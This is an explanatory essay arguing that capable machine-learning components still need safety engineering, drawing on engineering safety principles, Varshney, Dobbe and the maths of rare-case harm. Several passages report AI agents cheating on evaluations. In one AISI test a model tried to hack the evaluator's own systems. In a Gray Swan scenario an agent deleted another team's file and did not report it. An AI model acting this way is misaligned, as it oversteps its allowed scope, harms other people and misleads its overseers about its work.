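# Why capable machine-learning components still need safety engineering

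## What safety means in engineering and four ways to achieve it

Safety engineering is the discipline of designing and running technical systems so that they rarely injure people or damage property or the environment. It is usually applied to boilers, bridges, railways, chemical plants and aircraft, and has worked extremely well in some of these fields. Commercial jets, for example, had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

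Engineers now use machine learning in systems such as cars, avionics and medical imaging. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas an ordinary component follows a specification that somebody wrote. A typical example is the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Many learned components are very capable, meaning that they perform well on average over a set of test cases. Whether a capable component needs further safety work, and whether methods that engineers developed for steam boilers are useful for learned software, depends a good deal on what engineers mean by "safe".

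### Hazard, harm and tolerable risk

The standard definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, their property or the environment. A hazard is anything that could be a source of harm. A lawn mower's spinning blade is a hazard even if nobody ever goes near it. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add that an unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its effects on people are severe enough. The effects of a poor film recommendation would normally not be severe enough.

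Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, usually by multiplying the two to get the expected harm. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing ten people carries a risk of 0.01 deaths a year, as does one with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person. No technical system has zero risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level a society currently accepts in a given setting.

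The level of risk people accept varies over time and between activities. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today, and the public tolerates far more deaths on the roads than in commercial aviation. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" as an adjective where it adds nothing. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because buyers tend to read "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

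Engineers specify safety functions to turn a tolerable risk into something a designer can build. IEC (2022), in an overview of its general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the example of a valve that should open in two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not burst. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which sets how dependable it has to be. If a machine without protection would kill someone about once in ten years, a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80, which is within the range of SIL 1, would reduce that to about once in 800 years, but would not make the accident less severe. The last column below lists the failure rates per hour of operation for each level, from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

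| Level | Factor by which the function cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

A dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is roughly one failure in 114,000 years. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats it as the lowest rate anyone can claim for a system in continuous use.

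Such figures are better suited to hardware that wears out than to mistakes. The IEC separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which have causes like a wrong specification, a software error or careless maintenance. HSE studied 34 control-system incidents and found that the primary cause of 44% was a wrong or incomplete specification. In more than 60% of the incidents, the fault was there before the system went into service.

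### How training produces a component

The specification of the pressure valve fits in one sentence. Nobody can write a comparable sentence for "pedestrian" in terms of the brightness of pixels, and this is a large part of why engineers turn to training. In supervised learning they collect many images and attach a label to each, such as "pedestrian". They then choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, the parameters. A deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units, may have millions or billions of parameters. The model turns each image into a prediction, a loss function scores how far the prediction is from the label, and an algorithm keeps changing the parameters so that the average score falls. With $m$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $h$ and a loss function $L$, training tries to make this quantity small:

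$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Machine-learning researchers call this average error score the empirical risk. The name can mislead in a discussion of safety, because the score need not have anything to do with injuries.

For controllers, which produce sequences of actions, engineers may use reinforcement learning instead. The program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Either way, the resulting behaviour is encoded in the parameters, and no person wrote it. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training images would not guarantee a correct output for the next image from the road, least of all under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

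### Risk and uncertainty

Calculating an expected cost requires probabilities, which people often don't know. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "under uncertainty" when they don't, or know them only roughly. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) classes a roulette bet as a decision under risk and a choice between two dinner parties as a decision under uncertainty. Uncertainty also includes cases in which people cannot list what might happen. The general term for this missing knowledge is epistemic uncertainty.

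Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, only dice, coins and roulette wheels give clean cases of risk, where the probabilities are known. An engineer with long records of how often a relay fails still has to guess whether that failure rate will hold in new surroundings. Treating the probabilities as known is often a sensible simplification, but it doesn't work for some gaps in knowledge. For example, some drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and nobody could have put a meaningful probability on that before the brakes were on the road.

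Even in ordinary strength tests, engineers often have too few measurements of a material to tell which of two standard curves, the gamma or the lognormal, describes how its strength varies. The choice hardly matters for typical specimens, but the two curves can give very different estimates for the rare, very weak specimens that designers most need to know about.

This suggests that the official definition may be too narrow. ISO/IEC explain "safe" as protected from recognised hazards, which leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Niklas Möller, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argued in his dissertation, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), for a concept of safety that explicitly includes epistemic uncertainty. On that view, engineers can make a design safer by making known harms rarer or milder, or by reducing the potential for harms that nobody can estimate. The wider concept seems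 to describe what engineers do better, because many of their oldest habits make little sense as responses to known probabilities alone.

### The four categories

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) groups 24 principles from the safety literature under four headings: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh later used the same headings for machine learning.

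Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen cannot have a hydrogen fire. The builder could instead keep the hydrogen and add equipment to prevent ignition, but the airship would then be safe from fire only if the builder had thought of every way a spark might arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), which Hansson also wrote, prefers removal mainly because an unforeseen chain of events can still set off a hazard as long as it exists.

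Removing one hazard can introduce another. As the chemical engineer Hendershot (2004) explains in *Inherently Safer Design*, a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Early refrigerators used substances such as ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, and sulfur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced these substances with chlorofluorocarbons, which eliminated those dangers. Much later, people discovered that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the environment, and industry had to start phasing them out.

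A safety reserve is spare capacity beyond the expected load. If the heaviest traffic on a bridge will weigh 100 tonnes and the engineers build it to carry 200, the bridge has a safety factor of 2 (the ratio) and a safety margin of 100 tonnes (the difference). The minimum distance between aircraft in flight is a safety margin too. Hansson reports five things that safety factors are supposed to cover in structural engineering:

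- loads heavier than anyone foresaw
- material worse than anyone foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Only the loads and materials on the list can be treated statistically, and even for those there is little data on the extremes. The other items are errors by engineers. A safety factor of 2 leaves room for some of these errors, although it doesn't measure how likely they are.

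Safe fail means that a system stays safe when its intended operation fails. When the pressure in a steam boiler gets too high, a valve opens and lets the steam out. When a train driver falls asleep and lets go of the dead man's handle, the train stops. Both devices interrupt normal operation, so the approach needs a safe state that the system can reach in time. Such a state is easier to find for a train than for an aircraft in flight.

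Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings. They can catch problems that no designer anticipated, because a trained operator can notice that something looks odd. But they depend on people doing what they should. ISO/IEC rank information for users last, after inherently safe design and after guards and protective devices, and state that users might not follow it.

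Safety methods can be grouped in other ways. Hansson's 2006 list also has four entries, but only inherently safe design and safety factors match the four here. His other two are negative feedback, which includes the boiler valve and the dead man's handle, and multiple independent barriers. He mentions training and maintenance outside the list. His encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* lists eight methods. *Handbook of Safety Principles* (Möller, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) has 32 chapters and uses five categories, with a chapter on inherently safe design under "Demonstrability".

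Chemical engineers classify safety measures differently, as inherent, passive, active or procedural. Hendershot illustrates the categories with grass cutting. Using a string trimmer is an inherent measure because it has no blade. The metal deck of a rotary mower is passive because it keeps feet away from the blade just by being there. A dead man's switch is active because it has to detect that the operator has let go and then disengage the blade. Telling the operator to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural. Hendershot considers this the usual order of effectiveness, most effective first, but not always.

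The schemes can classify the same technique differently. One of Hendershot's passive measures is a vessel that can withstand 200 pounds per square inch, used for a reaction that could reach 120 at most. Möller and Hansson would presumably call this a safety reserve, with a factor of about 1.7. Which heading a technique falls under therefore matters little, but the headings are useful as a checklist of different things to try.

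### The lifeboats

Independent barriers have no heading of their own in the 2008 scheme, but they show most clearly why engineers do more than the probabilities seem to require. Engineers arrange protections in a chain so that if one fails, the next is still intact. If three safety valves each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a billion. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if all three are in the same factory hall, one fire can destroy them or one maintenance mistake can disable them. Their failures are then not independent, and the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't hold.

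The Titanic had a double-bottomed hull with sixteen watertight compartments, and could float with four of them flooded. Its owners believed it was unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that the probability of sinking is extremely low. Their cost-benefit analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and that the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson asks whether the naval engineer should then leave out the lifeboats.

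He thinks a good engineer should keep them. The calculation may be wrong, and an error could lead to disaster. Suppose the analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have overlooked something serious that makes the real chance one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the analysis.

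Someone who believes that probabilities can capture all uncertainty, as some decision theorists do, can fairly call this a better risk calculation, and might well keep the lifeboats too. But the extra numbers it needs are hard to estimate. The one in a thousand above was made up, and a real analyst could not do much better, because the figure has to cover errors that the analyst has not found. Hansson makes the same point about safety factors, arguing that it is hard to see how a calculation could include an accurate correction for the possibility that it is wrong.

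Hansson's argument has a gap, because it sets no limit on how many protections to add. The analysis of the lifeboats may be wrong, just as the analysis of the hull may be, so the same reasoning would seem to justify a second set of lifeboats, and then a third. Hansson leaves the decision to the engineer's judgement, supported by probability calculations. His argument is much stronger for lifeboats, which can help whatever made the ship sink, than for a protection that only works against causes the analysts have already listed.

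## Why a capable learned component still needs safety engineering

Hansson's shipbuilder needed lifeboats even with an excellent hull. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, made a similar case about machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney argues that whether learned systems turn out to be simple tools, general intelligences that surpass people, or something in between, they are parts of larger systems made up of people and technology, and "may have to be engineered with safety in mind". Varshney and Alemzadeh later repeated the sentence almost unchanged.

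### Where the claim comes from

Both papers cite *The AI Wars* by Ariel Conn (2015) for that sentence. The article appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and covers a debate among AI researchers at a machine-learning conference that December. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI research, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, thought human-level AI was too distant to be worth their time. Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri.

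Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought it more responsible to prepare for a change of that size. Gary Marcus of New York University wanted people to prepare for "better AI" as well as human-level AI, because problems of security and risk had already appeared. Ng, who was on the other side of the debate, was still glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI. Conn found more disagreement about when to start safety work than about whether to do it, and also remarked that an AI able to think would be neither a person nor just an instrument.

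Conn's article supplies the range of opinion, from mere tool to something more, but does not discuss components, larger systems or safety engineering. Varshney claims that on any of these views, learned systems are parts of larger systems and may need safety engineering for that reason. This claim is useful because it does not depend on forecasts. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model has to decide how far to rely on it this year, regardless of whether LeCun or Legg was right about the coming decades.

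### The argument in steps

Varshney doesn't set the argument out formally. Put together from the two papers and from later work on system safety, it goes roughly like this:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in use, and a learned component is only one part of that system.
2. A component can do its intended job reliably while the system still harms people.
3. Developers usually measure capability as average performance over test cases.
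4. Severe harm tends to come from rare or unfamiliar cases, which hardly move an average.

A system with a high capability score may still be unsafe, so where its errors could seriously hurt people, somebody has to make it safe by other means.

Safety is a property of the whole system. A pedestrian detector that is harmless in an app for sorting photographs can kill somebody in a car, even with the same error rate. In the car, the danger also depends on the speed, the brakes and whether radar also monitors the road. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu et al., 2021), a survey of about 300 papers, therefore uses "safety" for the whole system and "dependability" for the model's ability to keep prediction errors low.

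The need for safety engineering is less obvious for AI agents, where one model plans the work, carries it out and reports on it, and so seems to be nearly the whole system. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suggests that the rest of the system still matters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model under test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure, in which case the same model would have been part of a much more serious accident.

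Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems, taught that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A relief valve that always opens at the wrong pressure is reliable but dangerous, while a train whose brakes sometimes come on for no reason is unreliable but usually only delays its passengers. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lesson to AI.

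Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts where crime will happen. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness, but if the police already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily, their discretion will still produce more arrests there. Retraining the model on those arrests brings the bias back, even if the software never malfunctions.

Learned components have an additional problem, because reliability means performing an intended function and nobody has written that function down. Mohseni and colleagues warn of a mismatch between what the designer wanted and what the model learned. A model could follow the wrong rule with perfect consistency. Still, missing pedestrians is the main hazard for a pedestrian detector, so a more reliable detector will usually make the car safer.

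A capability score is an average, so it doesn't show how serious a component's mistakes are. A detector that gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right scores 99% whether it mistook 100 plastic bags for pedestrians or failed to detect 100 children at dusk.

Developers can use the loss function to make some errors count more than others. For example, they could make failing to detect a child count a thousand times as much as a false alarm. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider this an advantage of machine learning over other fields, because it lets designers specify explicitly how bad each outcome is. This weighting helps with harms that the developer has thought of and has examples of, but it helps much less with situations that are missing from the data.

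**Harm comes from rare cases.** Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model for predicting which IBM employees would resign within six months. The data might include an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. The model would still make a prediction for this person, but without evidence from similar employees, the prediction would depend on assumptions built into that type of model. The average accuracy over the whole workforce would look the same whether the prediction was right or wrong.

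That example shows why rare cases are hard to predict, but not that most harm comes from them. Varshney states that premise as a general observation, without figures, and it seems to be the weakest of the four. Harm can also extend well beyond a few unusual cases. In a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, more than 26,000 families faced false accusations of fraud, and Dobbe reports that the authorities had used a risk-classification system.

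If a component can be reliable while the system does harm, a capability score cannot establish safety, whether the harm is rare or common. Rarity affects how likely ordinary testing is to miss the problem. The argument does not show that capable components are dangerous. A very capable one may well be safe, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

### Where average error is enough

Varshney wants only some learned components to get the kind of safety engineering that boilers get. He divides applications into two types. Type A covers decisions with profound effects on people, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Type B covers decisions made on a huge scale with small consequences, such as how much to compress a video stream or which news story to put at the top of a web page. For Type B, developers can concentrate on reducing average error.

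Capable learned components still need safety engineering because of uncertainty as well as the harm their mistakes can do. A news site can train on billions of clicks, test alternatives on live users and measure the average over millions more, so little about its situation stays unknown. A hospital, however, may use a model on a handful of patients who differ from the people in the training data. Varshney notes that high stakes and high uncertainty need not go together in principle, but thinks they usually do in practice.

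Varshney and Alemzadeh later divided machine-learning applications into three categories. In their view, safety needs attention in cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, and in decision sciences, such as parole and lending, but mostly not in data products, such as spam filters and advertising. If someone sees an advertisement for a worse-paid job and ends up with a worse life, they don't consider this a safety issue because the harm is delayed and hypothetical.

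The distinction between Type A and Type B sensibly limits the claim, but it is hard to maintain for two reasons. First, the type depends on how a component is used. Speech recognition is Type B when it subtitles a comedy and Type A when it records a drug dose, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which its customers will do. Second, scale can turn small risks into large ones. If a product has a billion users and seriously harms one in a million, it harms a thousand people, even though the average user notices nothing.

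### Does capability bring safety?

A serious argument against this extra work is that the quickest way to a safer car may be a better detector, since a car that misses fewer pedestrians will hit fewer of them. Varshney and Alemzadeh partly agree, saying that training automatically reduces the probability of harms. Extra safety work can also lead to deaths by delaying a safer system. Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year and a learned driving system would kill 500. If audits delayed the system by a year, 500 more people would die.

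Capability is more likely to bring safety where harm comes from a lack of skill than where a system uses its skill in a way that nobody wanted. Tests of cheating by AI agents are useful because they examine the second case. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. In its hacking tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer network, and it can cheat by, for example, searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test.

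All the models that AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese-language report *最新安全评估报告* by 茄子 (2026). AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training affect the behaviour a good deal. But a comparison of only five models with such similar rates could not reveal a moderate trend even if there was one. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, a gap small enough to be chance.

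Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, published a larger comparison in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One task was to free up space in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. An agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent would have received full marks on a test that only measured free disk space.

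Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results only partly support the optimists. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, and the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Models with freely available weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot ranked near the bottom, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But the two worst results came from closed models by major developers, Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%). Rates also differed within Google's Gemini 4 family, where one model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 18.6%.

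The ranking could mean that capability reduces cheating, but it fits equally well with some companies training harder against cheating than others. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing models with similar capability but different safety training, or with similar safety training but different capability. If the second explanation is right, the low rates result from safety work and don't justify skipping it.

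Even at the lowest published rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent that does 1,000 similar tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day. Whether this matters depends on the task, and the published rate is an average over 25 scenarios. AISI points out that cheating at the same rate can also become more harmful as models improve, because a more capable model may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own results in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

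The stronger part of the objection is that people die during a delay. Safety engineering aims for tolerable risk, not zero risk, so anyone who demands more proof should count those deaths. But the figure of 500 lives is only right if we know how many people the new system would kill. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it would kill 500 people a year, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw would make it kill 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then 1,450 a year, more than the human drivers would cause.

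Now suppose the operators monitor the system closely and can withdraw it within a month if the flaw appears. In the bad case, about 830 people die in that month and human drivers kill about 920 in the other eleven, so the total is 1,750 instead of 10,000. Expected deaths fall to 625, so deploying the system at once is better than waiting.

All these numbers are invented, although crash records from robotaxis can replace some of them. The example still shows that safety engineering and speed do not always conflict. Early deployment is reasonable here because there is a way to detect the flaw and withdraw the system, which is a safety measure.

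### How the four categories carry over

Varshney proposed a machine-learning counterpart for each of the four categories of engineering safety. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, a group at the chipmaker NVIDIA and Texas A&M University, then adapted the list to self-driving cars in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The 2021 survey, which has the same first author, revised the list again.

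| Category | Varshney, 2016 | Mohseni and colleagues, 2020 | Mohseni and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Models that people can interpret; only inputs that are causally related to the outcome | Specification, transparency and formal verification, all judged far from ready | Transparency, specification, verification and testing |
| Safety reserves | Training for the worst plausible conditions; limits on extra harm to protected groups | "Safety margin": robustness to new surroundings and corrupted inputs | "Enhancing performance and robustness": larger networks, better training, more varied data |
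| Safe fail | The model declines to answer and a person decides | Estimates of uncertainty; detectors for errors and unfamiliar inputs | "Run-time error detection", now including deliberate attacks |
| Procedural safeguards | Software that guides and warns its operators; open code and data | Outside the main scheme: clearer information for drivers | Outside the main scheme: design of the interaction between people and AI |

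The three papers agree most on safe fail. Each proposes some signal that the model is beyond its competence, followed by a switch to something safer. They use the term "inherently safe design" for mostly different things. Varshney means removing a cause of harm, such as an input that happens to predict well in the training data but may mislead later. Mohseni and colleagues (2021) mean a model that is error-free, or provably error-free, within its intended domain. Such a proof would be very valuable, but it is closer to guaranteeing perfect reliability than to removing a hazard, such as the hydrogen in an airship.

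The 2021 survey classes tools that explain a trained neural network as inherently safe design. Varshney and Alemzadeh explicitly exclude such tools because the explanation is not the rule the network actually uses to make its predictions. Their position is more convincing, since reading a plausible but inaccurate explanation removes no hazard from the system and may lead an engineer to trust the system more.

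Safety reserves changed the most. A bigger safety margin is better for a bridge, but worse in the 2020 paper, where the term means the difference between a model's performance in training and its performance in the open world. Varshney's version is also a shortfall that designers try to keep small, but it keeps part of the original idea because the designer has to plan for the worst of several possible conditions, not the expected one.

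By 2021 the reserve category had become "enhancing performance and robustness", with larger networks among its techniques, and was hard to distinguish from capability. This may be good advice for building models, but a developer who follows it has mostly made the component better at its task, and the argument was that this is not enough. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies concern the dependability of the model, not the safety of a complex system as a whole.

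Part of the difficulty is that the older methods assume ordinary software. Both papers cite an analysis that found that about 40% of the methods in the software part of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, do not apply to machine learning. For example, the standard expects engineers to trace each piece of the design back to a written requirement, but a neural network has no such requirements and no readable pieces of design to trace.

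### The objection from system safety

Dobbe's criticism goes beyond the choice of techniques. Following Leveson, he holds that no set of choices about a model can make a system safe, because safety depends on how the model, its users, the organisation around them and the rules they work under interact. He criticises AI safety research that concentrates on reward functions, training data and types of model. Three of the four rows in the table consist largely of measures with this focus, and the two later versions leave the fourth row out of the main scheme.

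Dobbe would begin somewhere else. Designers should first name the states that the whole system must never enter, then work out constraints that keep it out of them, and give particular people the responsibility for each constraint. A constraint can apply to the software, to a working procedure or to the law. To find the gaps, Dobbe uses four conditions that Leveson requires of anything that controls a process, whether it is a person or a machine:

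- a goal, including the safety constraints it has to enforce
- some means of affecting the process
- some means of observing the state of the process
- an adequate model of how the process behaves

Dobbe uses the Dutch benefits scandal to show what happens when most of these are missing. The risk-classification system could affect families because it influenced decisions. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, did not represent what a false accusation would do to a family, and had no safeguards against making one. Many families built up large debts and had to sell their homes or vehicles. A more accurate classifier would have accused fewer innocent families, but it would not have given those it still accused a way to contest the decision. Dobbe thinks a proper analysis would have made this one of the system's constraints.

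Varshney can fairly reply that his argument starts from the premise that learned components belong to larger systems of people and technology, and that procedural safeguards are by definition measures outside the core design. Varshney and Alemzadeh also say that developers can pursue safety through "socio-technical components beyond the core machine learning algorithm". An appeals process for accused families would clearly fit the fourth category, procedural safeguards.

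The reply shows that what Dobbe wants fits within the four categories, but not that anyone using them would think of it. Varshney's examples in the fourth category are software that helps people set up a model correctly, and the publication of code and data. Neither would have done much to help a Dutch family facing a demand for money it did not owe. The categories list remedies, so an engineer can't use them to identify which hazards a system has.

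Dobbe's approach makes it difficult to say where the analysis should stop, because it includes institutions and working culture. A small company that makes a pedestrian detector cannot redesign traffic law. Leveson's practical answer, as Dobbe presents it, is to include the conditions the designers have some control over and assign the rest to whoever does control them. The designers still need remedies for the conditions they include, and the table lists some. A car maker that has identified "moving fast towards a person the detector has missed" as a state to avoid will probably want a better detector, a second sensor and a lower speed limit after dark.

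## The mathematics of average error, rare harm and testing

Developers train a learned component by lowering its average error, and they usually test it by measuring a similar average. How badly they can misjudge the risk from such an average depends on how common dangerous inputs are and how much harm each mistake causes.

### Empirical risk minimisation

Training lowers the empirical risk, the average loss over a set of labelled examples. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a quantity, developers often use the squared error, so a model that estimates the distance to the car ahead as 23 metres when it is 20 gets a loss of 9.

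Ideally, developers would minimise the expected loss over everything the model will meet, counting each kind of input as often as it occurs. With $X$ for an input and $Y$ for its correct label, this is the true risk of a model $h$:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]$$

Nobody can calculate the true risk of a pedestrian detector, because nobody knows how often each possible image turns up on the road. Developers therefore use empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average loss over the training examples. Ideally, they draw these examples independently of one another and from the conditions in which the model will work. They then estimate the true risk by averaging the loss over examples not used in training.

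The method relies on the law of large numbers: the average of many independent draws is usually close to the expected value. For example, a detector with a true error rate of 1% will usually have a measured error rate between 0.8% and 1.2% on 10,000 new images. The images must be new because a large network can memorise its training examples and still do badly on others.

True risk, like risk in engineering, is an expected loss. The two would be the same quantity if the loss measured harm to people and the examples came from the conditions of use. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe four ways these conditions can fail.

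The training examples may come from the wrong distribution. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, notes that the guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs in use are concentrated where training data was sparse, the error can be arbitrarily large. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that learns from patients at a university hospital and is then used at a hospital that mostly treats veterans or people from rural areas. If developers know how the new patients differ, they can correct for some of the mismatch. Varshney and Alemzadeh worry more about cases in which nobody can know how the inputs will differ from the training data.

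Even a sample from the right distribution leaves large regions almost empty. Predictions there depend on assumptions built into the type of model, as with the IBM employee in Australia. Suppose someone measures a car's braking distance only at speeds between 50 and 60 km/h. If the car brakes at a steady 7 metres per second squared, a straight line can match the true curve to within about 15 centimetres over that range, so the measurements alone give no strong reason to prefer the curve. But at 120 km/h the line predicts 56 metres, while the true distance is 79 metres.

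The third problem is that true risk is an average over infinitely many cases, while a hospital may use a model on only 20 patients. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake among them, and even one mistake is an error rate of 5%. This seems a weaker point than the others, because the expected number of mistakes is only 0.2 and most such hospitals would see none. Still, a good long-run average gives an individual patient little reassurance.

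Finally, the loss may not measure human harm. A standard loss function compares only the prediction with the label, so it penalises missing a pedestrian 80 metres away on the pavement as much as missing one directly in front of the car. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a loss based on human harm may also have to depend on the input. They think it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes for robots and cars, let alone quantify the harm of each. The harm assigned to an error can also depend on whose point of view the developer takes. A lender and a rejected applicant will probably disagree about how bad it is to refuse a good loan.

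### When rare inputs carry most of the cost

Average error and expected harm can be very different. Suppose 99.99% of a component's inputs are ordinary. The component gets 0.1% of these wrong, and each mistake, such as a needless tap on the brakes, causes 1 unit of harm. The other 0.01% are rare inputs, such as a person lying in the road at night. The component gets half of these wrong, and each mistake causes 10,000 units of harm.

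Out of a million inputs, 999,900 are ordinary and 100 are rare. The component makes about 1,000 mistakes on the ordinary inputs, causing 1,000 units of harm, and 50 on the rare inputs, causing 500,000. Its average error is about 0.105%, so a developer could advertise an accuracy of 99.9% even though mistakes on the rare inputs cause 99.8% of the harm.

| Situation | Average error | Cost per million inputs |
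|---|---|---|
| Original component | 0.105% | 501,000 |
| Half the error on ordinary inputs | 0.055% | 500,500 |
| Half the error on rare inputs | 0.102% | 251,000 |
| Ten times as many rare inputs | 0.150% | 5,001,000 |

Halving the error on ordinary inputs nearly halves the average error but reduces the harm by only 0.1%. Halving the error on rare inputs halves the harm, but changes the average error too little for even a test on a million inputs to detect reliably.

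The last row is the most worrying because only the component's surroundings have changed. Perhaps the operator moved it from a sunny city to a dark, wet one. The average error rises from 0.105% to 0.150%, which looks tolerable, but the cost rises almost tenfold. The National Academies warn that this kind of change is a particular problem for learned components, because training tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones.

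The result depends on the numbers. The rare inputs are about 10,000 times less common than the ordinary ones, but the component fails on them 500 times as often and each failure does 10,000 times as much harm. If a rare failure did 20 units of harm instead of 10,000, the two groups would contribute equally. If it did 1 unit, the average error would be a good guide. Rare cases therefore don't always cause most of the harm, and somebody has to estimate the frequencies, the error rates and the harm per failure for each application.

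A developer who weights the loss function by the harm each error causes will have too few rare examples. A training set of 100,000 images would contain only about ten, and nearly all of the weighted average would depend on them. A test on 10,000 inputs would include one rare input on average, and more than a third of such tests would include none.

Dietterich recommends deliberately producing the rare cases in a simulator, then correcting for their higher frequency by multiplying each simulated case by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the simulation. If rare inputs make up 0.01% of normal operation but half of the simulation, each one counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, of a case. A thousand simulated inputs would then include about 250 failures on rare inputs, which together count as 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by the thousand inputs gives the correct rate of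 50 failures per million.

Dietterich also reports a test of a runway-detection system. The system failed in 0.6% of randomly sampled cases and in 57.2% of cases chosen by a search that concentrated on its weak spots. After correction for that concentration, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, close to the rate from random sampling.

This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the correction depends on knowing how common the rare cases are. If they are ten times more common than the developer thinks, the estimate will be ten times too low. A simulator also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to include.

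### How much a clean record can prove

Developers can avoid some of these assumptions by running the real system for a long time and counting failures. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$, and this drops to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

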